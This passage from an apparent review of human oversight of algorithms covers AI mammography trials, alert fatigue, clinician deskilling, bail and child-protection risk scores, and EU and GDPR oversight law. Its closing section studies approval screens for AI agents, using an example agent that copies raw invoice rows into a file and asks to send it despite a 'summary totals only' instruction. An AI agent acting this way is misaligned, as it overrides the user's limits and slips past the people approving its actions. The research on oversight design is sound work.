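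The ratio of the two interval-cancer rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had set a margin of 20%, so they would call the AI procedure non-inferior if the confidence interval excluded a rate more than 20% higher than with two radiologists. The upper limit was 18% higher, which narrowly meets this standard. The news report *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (ecancer, 2026) described the result as a 12% reduction in later cancer diagnoses, but a difference of 11 cancers could easily be due to chance.

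The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031), but it is weaker evidence of benefit than it may seem. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of screen-detected and interval cancers, so it rises whenever screening finds more cancers, even if no fewer appear later. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%.

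Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers at screening, but interval cancers fell by only 11. Unless chance explains the gap, most of the other 65 would probably have been found at a later screening round or would never have caused harm. Finding harmless cancers, known as overdiagnosis, leads to unnecessary treatment, and Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer. The types of cancer are partly reassuring. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and most of this increase was in small cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into the surrounding tissue, and in situ cancers of the lowest grade did not increase.

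The trial can't show which part of the procedure raised detection, because the AI group received the triage to one or two readers, the visible scores, the marks and the instruction about the top 1% all together. Taking the second reader away from 90% of examinations is unlikely to have raised detection by itself, so the marks and scores probably did. To test this, researchers would need separate groups with triage alone, marks alone, both and neither. An office that adopted only the triage, to save on staff, could not count on finding as many cancers as were found in MASAI.

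The result also depends on which cancers the model gives a score of 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* compared two versions of a commercial model on Norwegian mammograms. The older version gave the top score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and the newer version to 93.5%. For interval cancers, which radiologists had missed at screening, the share was about 45% with both versions. An update can therefore change how many cancers get a second reader even if the cut-off stays the same. With either version, more than half of the interval cancers would still have had only one reader.

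### The PRAIM study

PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites, kept two readers for every mammogram and used the model's score to prompt them. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes the software, made by the company Vara, which had two cut-offs. It tagged the 57% of examinations that scored below the lower cut-off as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. For the roughly 1.5% that scored above the upper cut-off, it activated a "safety net". The radiologist first read these examinations without help, and if they judged one unsuspicious, an alert marked the suspect area and prompted them to reconsider. The safety net is a form of the contradiction-only display that Kokje and colleagues tested on face matching, restricted to cases where the model's confidence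 is high.

Among the 260,739 women in the AI group, the safety net worked as follows:

| Step | Examinations |
|---|---|
| Score above the upper cut-off | 3,959 |
| Alert shown because the radiologist saw nothing suspicious | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| Woman recalled for further tests | 541 |
| Cancer diagnosed | 204 |

Eisemann and colleagues say that radiologists would otherwise have missed these 204 cancers, although another radiologist also read each mammogram and might have caught some of them. After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The 204 cancers amount to about 0.8 per 1,000 women, so the safety net could account for most of this increase. More than half of the increase in PRAIM was in situ cancer, compared with less than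 a third in MASAI, so overdiagnosis is a greater concern in PRAIM. Eisemann and colleagues have not yet reported interval cancers.

The study's main weakness is that women were not randomly assigned to the groups. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI software for each examination, and they could see the "normal" tag before choosing. An examination counted towards the AI group if at least one of its two readers used the software. Some radiologists read the examinations tagged "normal" with the AI software and then switched to their usual program for the rest, partly because the AI software lacked a useful zoom function. This left the control group with more suspicious mammograms than it would otherwise have had.

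When the researchers learned of this habit, they changed their analysis. They estimated how likely each examination was to end up in the AI group, given who read it and whether it had a "normal" tag, and gave most weight to examinations that could have gone either way. The correction made a large difference:

| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
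| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

More than half of the gain in detection and the finding that recalls did not rise both depend on the adjustment. Several checks support the method. In one, the researchers looked for an effect where there should be none and found a difference of 0.8%, but the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so a sizeable bias could remain. MASAI is therefore the better evidence that flags can raise detection. PRAIM adds a detailed record of how radiologists responded to flags.

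### Alerts that people reject or ignore

Alert fatigue is a decline in people's response to alerts after they have seen many, especially many false ones. Radiologists in PRAIM rejected 52% of the alerts they saw (1,156 of 2,233). This rate alone doesn't show fatigue, because most of the alerts were probably false. Only 9% of them led to a cancer diagnosis, even though they came from the most suspicious 1.5% of examinations. One reason is that an alert appears only after a radiologist has found nothing, so the more obvious cancers don't trigger one. Whether the radiologists were right to reject so many alerts depends on how many women with rejected alerts later develop cancer, which the researchers plan to track.

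The alerts in PRAIM were also rare, at fewer than one for every 100 women. Hospital alerts can be frequent and inaccurate. Sánchez recounts an outside evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals used to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Across 38,455 hospital stays, the model flagged 33% of the patients who had sepsis and 17% of those who did not, and 12% of its alerts were right. For every 1,000 patients, these rates imply about 22 correct alerts, 44 missed cases and 159 false alarms. A nurse or doctor sees these alerts one patient at a time and can't easily tell how often they are right. The evaluation shows a cause of alert fatigue, but it did not measure how staff responded.

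Fatigue changes the best cut-off. In the example of 10,000 women, a false-alarm rate of 10% gives 1,085 flags, 95 of them on cancers, while a rate of 1% gives 172 flags, 73 of them on cancers. If reviewers examine every flag properly, the lower cut-off finds more cancers. But if the extra flags tire them so much that they dismiss more than about a quarter of the flagged cancers, the stricter cut-off finds more, with far less work.

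An office can't tell from the rejection rate alone whether this is happening, because a high rate may be the right response to a poor model. A rise in rejections over time would be more informative if the mix of cases and the model stayed the same. The office could also add some cases with known answers and count how many correct flags people dismiss.

People can also follow flags too readily when the early ones are right. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Real screening software makes fewer errors, so the size of the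 effect in practice is uncertain.

### Missed cases that carry no flag

A missing flag can make people less careful too. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers judged 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included an unusual number of AI errors.

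In the example, the model doesn't flag 10 of the 100 cancers. A reader with 71% sensitivity would find about seven of those 10, and one with 39% would find about four. Missing roughly three more cancers is serious for those women, but gains on the flagged cancers can easily make up for the loss overall. If flags raised the reader's sensitivity on the other 90 cancers by just four percentage points, the reader would find more cancers in total than without the model.

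PRAIM's figures follow the same pattern. The researchers ran the model on every mammogram, but only radiologists who used the AI software saw the "normal" tag.

| Examinations that the model scored as normal | Tag visible to at least one reader | Tag hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among these examinations, but would have found about 36 at the rate seen when the tag was hidden. The difference of 16 is small compared with the 204 from the safety net. With such small numbers it is on the edge of statistical significance, and the tag may not be the cause, since radiologists chose when to use the software. They did spend less time on these examinations, with a median reading time of 16 seconds, compared with 30 seconds for examinations with neither tag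 nor alert and 99 seconds for safety-net examinations. Saving time on low-risk cases is one purpose of the tag, so an office has to judge how many missed cancers the saved time is worth.

### Loss of unaided skill

People who rely on flags for months could also become worse at the task without them. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark possible growths on the live video. A standard measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

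Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. Because the centres were taking part in a trial, they used the software on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the software was introduced with those from AI-free days in the three months after.

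| | Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software, unaided | 795 | 28.4% |
| After its introduction, unaided | 648 | 22.4% |
| After its introduction, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6.0 points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the drop remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the software become less focused and motivated without it. They cite an eye-tracking experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less when the software was on, as if the doctors were waiting for its marks.

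Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, raised several objections in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so doctors may have been tired or rushed. New software often brings other changes in how a clinic works. Three months is also a short time for doctors averaging more than 27 years' experience to lose a skill.

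The doctors' total work may have grown much less than the number of colonoscopies did, which weakens the objection about workload. According to Budzyń and colleagues, the number rose mainly because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take patients from the waiting list. The count leaves out the screening colonoscopies that stopped. But the suspension strengthens another objection, that the patients in the second period were different in ways the researchers could not adjust for. The third row of the table also gives this objection some support. Randomised trials have found that such software raises the detection rate by about eight points on average, yet detection with the software in the second period was lower than unaided detection in the first. Something other than lost skill may have lowered detection on all days, although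 the software may also have helped these doctors little.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
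|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only significant change was that the inexperienced doctors improved while they had the software. Neither group did significantly better or worse after they stopped using it than before they started. This does not directly contradict the Polish study, because the Polish doctors worked with and without the software in the same weeks and may have kept the habit of expecting its marks, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary.

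The Norwegian trial could also have missed a real loss. For experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, almost as large as the one in the Polish study. The trial also excluded polyps under 5 mm. In the Polish study, the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change, so the missed growths may have been mostly small. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* treats a third study, by Okumura and colleagues, as reassuring because doctors' unaided detection did not decline after the software was introduced. But Pedersen and colleagues point out that ordinary improvement over that study's three years could hide a loss.

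In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may be moving their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel wall, rather than simply losing skill. They consider this safe only if doctors can still manage when the software is absent or wrong. They recommend regular periods of work with the software off, and separate records of performance with and without it. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues describe their study as a source of hypotheses and call for rigorous trials.

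If working with flags weakens unaided performance, trials may exaggerate the benefit of flags. Budzyń and colleagues point out that doctors in the unaided group of a colonoscopy trial may do worse than they did before they first used the software. In their data, detection with AI was 2.9 percentage points higher than unaided detection in the same months, but 3.1 points lower than the earlier unaided rate. MASAI could have the same problem, because the same 16 radiologists read for both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which group to read for. To rule this out, a trial would need a comparison group of radiologists who had not worked with the software.

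## Defaults, override rules and legal duties of human oversight

In the MASAI trial, radiologists were instructed to recall women with scores in the top 1%. They still made the final decision, but the instruction made recall the easier choice. An institution can set a default by recommending an action for each score. It can require anyone who departs from the default to give a written reason or get a supervisor's approval. It can also make an action mandatory above a certain score, which leaves people to decide only the remaining cases.

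All of these rules tend to reduce overrides, in which a person rejects the model's answer. Fewer overrides can raise or lower accuracy. At the usual reliance rates, the fact-checker who is right on 65% of claims alone overrides the 80%-accurate model on 289 of 1,000 claims and is right on 104 of them. A rule that stopped half of these overrides at random would raise accuracy from 72% to 76%. The specialist who is right on 85% of claims alone overrides a 70%-accurate model on 273 claims and is right on 204 of them. The same rule would lower the specialist's accuracy from 83% to 77%. A rule could do better than stopping overrides at random if it stopped more wrong overrides than correct ones, for example because having to write down a reason makes people notice when they lack one.

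### Recommendations that add no information

A recommendation is usually introduced with a new prediction, which makes it hard to tell which of them changed people's decisions. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, separated the two using a change in Kentucky's bail law. After an arrest, a court officer phoned a judge and described the case. The officer could also mention a checklist's rating (low, moderate or high) of the risk that the defendant would miss court or be rearrested. From June 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone rated low or moderate, but the checklist stayed the same. Judges could still demand money if they gave the officer a reason, and a few spoken words such as "flight risk" were enough.

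Albright compared about 131,000 cases from before and after the change. The comparison group was high-risk cases, for which the law made no recommendation. Release without money bail rose by about 50% among low- and moderate-risk defendants. This increase may partly have come from another part of the law, which required judges to consider the rating. To account for that, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the rating changes but the recommendation doesn't. From decisions there, Albright inferred that judges had already used the ratings in about 80% of cases. The recommendation alone raised release without money bail by 30% to 40% for defendants just below the high-risk boundary.

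Before the law, judges released 32% of all defendants without money bail, although 90% were in the low or moderate groups. An increase of half brings the share to roughly 50%, so judges still rejected the recommendation in about half of the cases it covered. The legislature had set an ambitious default, which recommended release for defendants with fewer than 14 points on the checklist. It could have used the same predictions to keep the release rate as it was by recommending release only for those with fewer than 4 points.

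Albright's explanation is that a recommendation lowers the price of a visible mistake. In a simple model, a judge demands money bail when

(chance of misconduct if released) × (blame for it) > (chance that money bail leads to detention) × (cost of detaining someone)

Suppose that half of the defendants given money bail stay in jail, and that a judge weighs the blame for a release that goes wrong four times as heavily as a detention. The judge then sets money bail for anyone whose risk of misconduct is above 12.5%. If the judge can point to a recommendation and the blame weighs only three times as heavily, the threshold rises to 16.7%. A defendant with a 15% risk is now released without money bail, even though the judge's estimate of the risk hasn't changed.

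Other evidence fits this account. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely just before the vote to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, and went back to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct hardly changed, so the added scrutiny made judges more compliant without making their decisions noticeably better. Albright also cites Hausman's study of American immigration detention, where releases fell by half after the risk tool stopped recommending release. Officers overrode the tool only slightly more often after the change, and supervisors became more likely to overrule the releases officers ordered. Supervisor review can therefore strengthen a default, whatever the default is. However, the tool's predictions changed at the same time, so the change in recommendations may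 not explain the whole fall in releases.

The effect of a default can also fade. In a large Texas county studied by Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025), the overnight introduction of risk assessment reduced pretrial detention by 8.5% and increased release on non-financial bond by 6.5%, but neither effect lasted longer than two months.

### Overrides that added errors

The Kentucky results show how much a default changed judges' decisions, but not whether the decisions that changed had been mistakes. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, addressed that question using 37,855 bail cases decided by 62 judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. An algorithm added up points for factors such as age, criminal record and current charges. It recommended detention in about 16% of cases and release in the rest. Judges could override it for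 any reason, and did so in 12% of the cases where it recommended release and 54% of those where it recommended detention.

Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared that judge's decisions with releasing the 80% whom the algorithm scored as safest. Simply counting the released defendants who missed court or were rearrested would be misleading, because a strict judge releases fewer risky people and so sees less misconduct, regardless of skill.

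Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so the researchers had to estimate how the algorithm's choices would have turned out. They relied on the court's rota, which assigned judges to defendants almost at random within a shift. Among defendants below a given score, some judges released nearly everyone and others released fewer. The researchers plotted each judge's misconduct rate against the judge's release rate and extended the line to 100%, which gives the expected misconduct rate if everyone below that score had been released. Without this extrapolation, the data are compatible with anything from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm.

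An estimated 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. Nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random. On average, misconduct among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm.

The skilled and less skilled judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who were similar on the factors it used, but they used other information differently. The less skilled judges gave too much weight to details such as an out-of-state address. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, although that case was little evidence about the next defendant. In a survey, they placed more importance on demographic factors such as race, while the skilled judges placed more on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

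A court can't easily use these findings to decide which judges should be allowed to override. The two groups had similar override rates and years of experience, and the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify the best 10%. Teaching judges which additional facts are worth considering may be more practical, though Angelova and colleagues did not test this.

### Overrides that removed errors

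A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers see how people respond to wrong scores. Workers on the county's child-protection hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that used administrative records to score each report from 1 to 20. If the score for a child's risk of being removed from home was 18 or more, the screen labelled the report a "mandatory screen-in", and workers needed a supervisor's approval to drop it. Faulty database queries returned zeros for some of the tool's inputs, so the screen sometimes displayed the wrong score.

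De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores that workers should have seen and compared them with the scores on the screen.

| Reports | Share that workers chose to investigate |
|---|---|
| All labelled "mandatory" | 66% |
| Labelled "mandatory" by mistake | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, correct score higher | almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, score correct or too high | about 30% |

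Workers found many of the cases that the faulty scores would have hidden. They investigated reports that deserved the "mandatory" label about equally often whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low. The outcomes of the investigations are a check that doesn't depend on the tool. Among investigated reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the agency accepted for services more than half of those with scores that were too low, compared with 15% of the others.

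Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of the reports that were labeled "mandatory" by mistake, compared with about 45% of all reports. Many of the families in these reports may still have been at considerable risk, since most wrong scores were close to the right ones. But a later version of the study, by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), also found a slight automation bias when dropping a report required a supervisor's approval. The approval rule seems to have let some of the tool's errors stand, although workers still dropped a third of the reports it covered.

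These workers could open the records that the tool used and see the correct entries, and they had learned to screen calls before the tool existed. Workers elsewhere may not have these advantages. A score based on missing data is also easier to catch than a wrong prediction based on correct data. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite an earlier study of miscalculated sentencing recommendations in Maryland, where judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly high but went along with mistakenly low ones for violent offences.

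A randomised trial in a Colorado county tested a similar tool without an approval rule. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, followed 4,681 children whose families had been reported to child protection. Teams of about five social workers decided which families to investigate. For about half of the households, chosen at random, the teams could look up a score from 1 to 20 but did not have to follow it. They looked it up in at least 73% of those decisions.

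Children whose teams had access to the score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the control group. A combined index of hospital visits associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which is only just statistically significant (p = 0.046). Teams with the score did not investigate more families overall or more children with high scores. However, the children they decided not to investigate later had fewer hospital visits associated with maltreatment than similar children in the control group, which suggests that these teams were better at recognising who was safe. Hospitals recorded these outcomes, so the results did not depend on the agency's view of its own decisions.

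The score summarised a family's history and left out the allegation in the latest call. A child with a long history could therefore get a high score even if the new report described nothing that the law counts as abuse, and a child with no history could get a low score despite a clear allegation of sexual abuse. A rule that made investigation mandatory above a certain score would have overridden what the team knew about the allegation. Grimon and Mills estimate that such a threshold would probably have led to worse results than the teams achieved, though no group in the trial worked under one.

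Transcripts from another Colorado county are less favourable to such tools. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed discussions of 207 reports in Douglas County, where only some teams could see a score. They found only two decisions that caseworkers changed because of a high score. Caseworkers ignored mid-range scores, and when they disagreed with a score, they said the tool relied too heavily on old records. But a score can influence a discussion without anyone saying they had changed their mind. In Grimon and Mills's trial, teams with access to the score wrote more often about family structure and about recent changes, and the benefits were largest in complicated cases.

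Supervisors in Northampton County responded to scores more directly. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, randomly varied access to a score across 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. When supervisors had the score, they ordered more foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others, and there were fewer later reports of maltreatment. Part of the drop in reports could come from the placements themselves, because a child in foster care no longer lives in the home that led to the first report.

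The different results for bail and child protection may be due to how much information people had beyond what was in the model. The bail judges generally decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, and the score already included most of what mattered in the report. The child-protection teams had a fresh allegation to discuss. The studies also make different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues compared judges' decisions with those of the algorithm alone, while the two randomised trials compared people who had a score with people who did not. Bail judges might also have done better with the algorithm than without it, in which case a trial of that kind would have shown a benefit.

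Taking discretion away can worsen performance even in routine work. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports a field experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency, where either a manager or an algorithm gave analysts their lists of cases. Replacing the managers' judgment with the algorithm lowered the share of cases completed on time by 5 percentage points. Separately, the researchers added a mild default, a suggested completion date, to randomly chosen cases, which raised the share by about 4 points.

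### Overrides that serve another goal

Some overrides look like errors only because the model predicts a single outcome while the person is responsible for several. In the early 2000s, Virginia added risk scores to its sentencing guidelines, partly to keep low-risk nonviolent offenders out of prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared defendants with scores just on either side of the cut-off for recommending diversion, an alternative to jail or prison. Those who narrowly qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Still, fewer than half of the people recommended for diversion received it.

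Stevenson and Doleac measured the overall effect by comparing offenders covered by the new scores with those not covered, before and after the change. Judges had shifted prison time from low-scoring to high-scoring defendants, but total prison time did not fall, and there was no robust evidence of less reoffending. Judges' leniency towards young defendants explains part of this. Young people reoffend more, so they had high scores. The probability of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points for young defendants relative to older ones, but would have risen by 15 if judges had followed every recommendation.

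If the only aim is to prevent crime, this leniency toward young defendants is a mistake. But courts have long given young people lighter sentences because they seem less to blame, and on that view the judges were right to depart from the score. Data on reoffending can't show which aim should count. Bail judges in the mid-Atlantic study, by contrast, could legally consider only the risk of misconduct, so Angelova and colleagues could treat misconduct as the measure of a good decision. Even where judges may consider a second goal, it doesn't justify every departure from the score. In the Virginia courts where judges responded most to the scores, racial disparities grew, partly because judges were more often lenient with white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same high score.

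In a field study by Kim and colleagues, restaurant inspectors ranked the restaurants they wanted to visit and then received an algorithm's ranking. According to Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, the inspectors were only two-thirds as likely to act on the algorithm's ranking as on their own. They attribute the weak response of both judges and inspectors to the advice arriving late. This low uptake doesn't by itself show that the inspectors chose badly. Determining that would require comparing the violations found at the restaurants on each list and knowing what else the inspectors were supposed to consider.

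### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include many used in credit scoring, hiring, public benefits and the courts. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output in any particular case, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

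Article 14 sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, border control, migration and asylum where it considers it disproportionate.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in 2026 the European Parliament and the Council agreed an amendment that delays them. They apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists by area, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as many medical devices.

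Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that the law authorises. Where the basis is a contract or consent, the person affected can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

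In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice narrowed an apparent way around the article, which was to have an employee approve each result so that the decision was not "solely" automated. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it her credit score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract, even if someone at the lender formally decides.

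Two newer rules address what a person must contribute to a decision. Under the United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement", and organisations must consider how far profiling produced the result when judging whether involvement is meaningful. California's privacy regulations on automated decision-making, which businesses must follow from January 2027, are more specific. Human involvement counts only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

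| Duty | Source | What it governs |
|---|---|---|
| A person takes part in the decision | GDPR, Article 22(1) | presence |
| The person's involvement is meaningful | UK Act of 2025 | presence, with a general test of quality |
| Overseers are competent and can override or stop the system | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | the person's abilities and powers |
| Overseers can remain aware of automation bias | AI Act, Article 14 | the person's state of mind, with support from the design |
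| The reviewer analyses the output and other information | California regulations | procedure |
| Two people separately confirm a biometric match | AI Act, Article 14 | procedure |
| Someone affected can be heard and contest the decision | GDPR, Article 22(3) | procedure, after the decision |

Only the last three duties prescribe steps for someone to take in a particular case. None of the rules specifies whether the person should judge before seeing the prediction, or sets a level of accuracy that the person and the system must reach together.

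### How the duties compare with the evidence

Awareness of automation bias helps somewhat. In Vicente and Matute's experiments, a general warning about AI errors reduced overreliance but did not eliminate it. The duty to make people aware of automation bias does not address underreliance, which loses the fact-checker more right answers than overreliance does. A warning about automation bias could make underreliance worse.

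The power to disregard an output helped in Allegheny County, where workers could check the records, but did harm on average in the bail study. Article 14 requires this power in both kinds of setting. The Act also requires overseers to understand the system's limits, which could help them tell good overrides from bad ones, but only if they also have evidence about the case that the system lacks.

Confirmation by two people has a more predictable effect. Suppose each person wrongly confirms 20% of false matches and rightly confirms 90% of true ones. If their errors are unrelated, both will confirm 4% of the false matches and 81% of the true ones. The rule therefore suits cases where acting on a false match is much worse than missing a true one. It protects less if the two people make the same mistakes, which is likely when both look at the same pair of similar faces. The Act requires them to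 verify the match separately, but doesn't require that the second person be unaware of the first person's answer. Its preamble also allows the person operating the system to be one of the two.

The SCHUFA ruling raises a different problem, because how often a bank clerk agrees with the score doesn't show whether the clerk's involvement is meaningful. A clerk who follows the score in nearly every case may be approving it without review, or may have examined each case and found that the score was usually right. If a bank encouraged its staff to override more often to prove meaningful involvement, it could end up with more wrong decisions, as in the bail study. Better evidence would be a judgment the clerk recorded before seeing the score, or the clerk's results on test cases where the score is known to be wrong.

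### Green's objection and the case for oversight

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that such rules assume abilities most people lack. Green surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and compared them with research on how people use such systems. People often can't tell when an algorithm is wrong, and explanations or training do not reliably fix this. Green also argues that the rules do harm, because they make it acceptable to adopt a flawed algorithm on the promise that someone will catch its mistakes. When the mistakes get through, the blame falls on front-line staff rather than on the officials who chose the system.

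Green proposes replacing the duty to have a person present with a duty to test the procedure. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's case.

The bail study supports Green's description of most decision-makers, but Allegheny County and the Colorado trial are exceptions. They weaken the claim that oversight fails in general without weakening the proposal, since an agency that had results like Colorado's could present those results.

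A common reply to Green is that catching errors is only one purpose of oversight. A reviewer who is no more accurate than the algorithm can still give reasons, listen to an objection and answer for the result. This reply is a strong argument for the GDPR's right to contest a decision, because a complaint often brings facts that the system never had, such as an error in a file or a recent change of circumstances. The child-protection studies suggest that people contribute most when they have such information.

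The reply is weaker as a defence of having a person review every prediction. Albright explains the Kentucky results by arguing that judges followed the recommendation because it took some of the blame off them, so a default can reduce the accountability that the judge's presence should provide. A right to complain also helps correct only some errors. A rejected applicant knows about the rejection and has a reason to challenge it. But in the Colorado county, families that the teams decided not to investigate often never learned that anyone had reported them, and a child wrongly left in danger is in no position to appeal.

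## Approving the actions of AI agents

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as email, files and web browsers. The person supervising it judges a proposed action, such as sending a message or deleting a file, rather than an answer about a single case. The supervisor can err by approving an unsafe action or refusing a harmless one.

People who approve an agent's actions may need evidence from its earlier steps. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor "summary totals only". The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is right and the file name is ordinary, but several steps earlier the agent copied raw invoice rows into the file. Nobody could tell from the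 request alone that sending the file would break the user's instruction.

The supervisor also has other things to do. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that the same person has to pursue their own goal with the agent, grant permissions, check its steps and foresee their consequences. A designer can bring this person in at different times:

| When the person decides | What they judge | Main drawback |
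|---|---|---|
| Before each action | one proposed action | constant interruptions |
| At intervals | the steps since the last check | some work to redo after an error |
| At the end | the finished result | an error may have spoiled every later step |
| In advance, by setting rules | a whole type of action | the rule may not fit a later case |

Products often combine these methods. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI's Operator agent asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks.

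### What the approval screen shows

Hossain and colleagues compared four approval screens with 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each screen. Every participant approved or refused 12 requests, six of which broke the user's instructions, for 960 decisions in total. The simplest screen gave only a short description of the action. Another added exact details, such as the file and the recipient. A third also showed the user's original instruction and a chronological log of all earlier steps.

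The last screen contained the same facts as the log, organised by consequence. It quoted the instruction, and a sentence above the buttons linked the action to the relevant earlier steps, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. People still had to decide whether this broke the instruction.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
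|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| Same facts, organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

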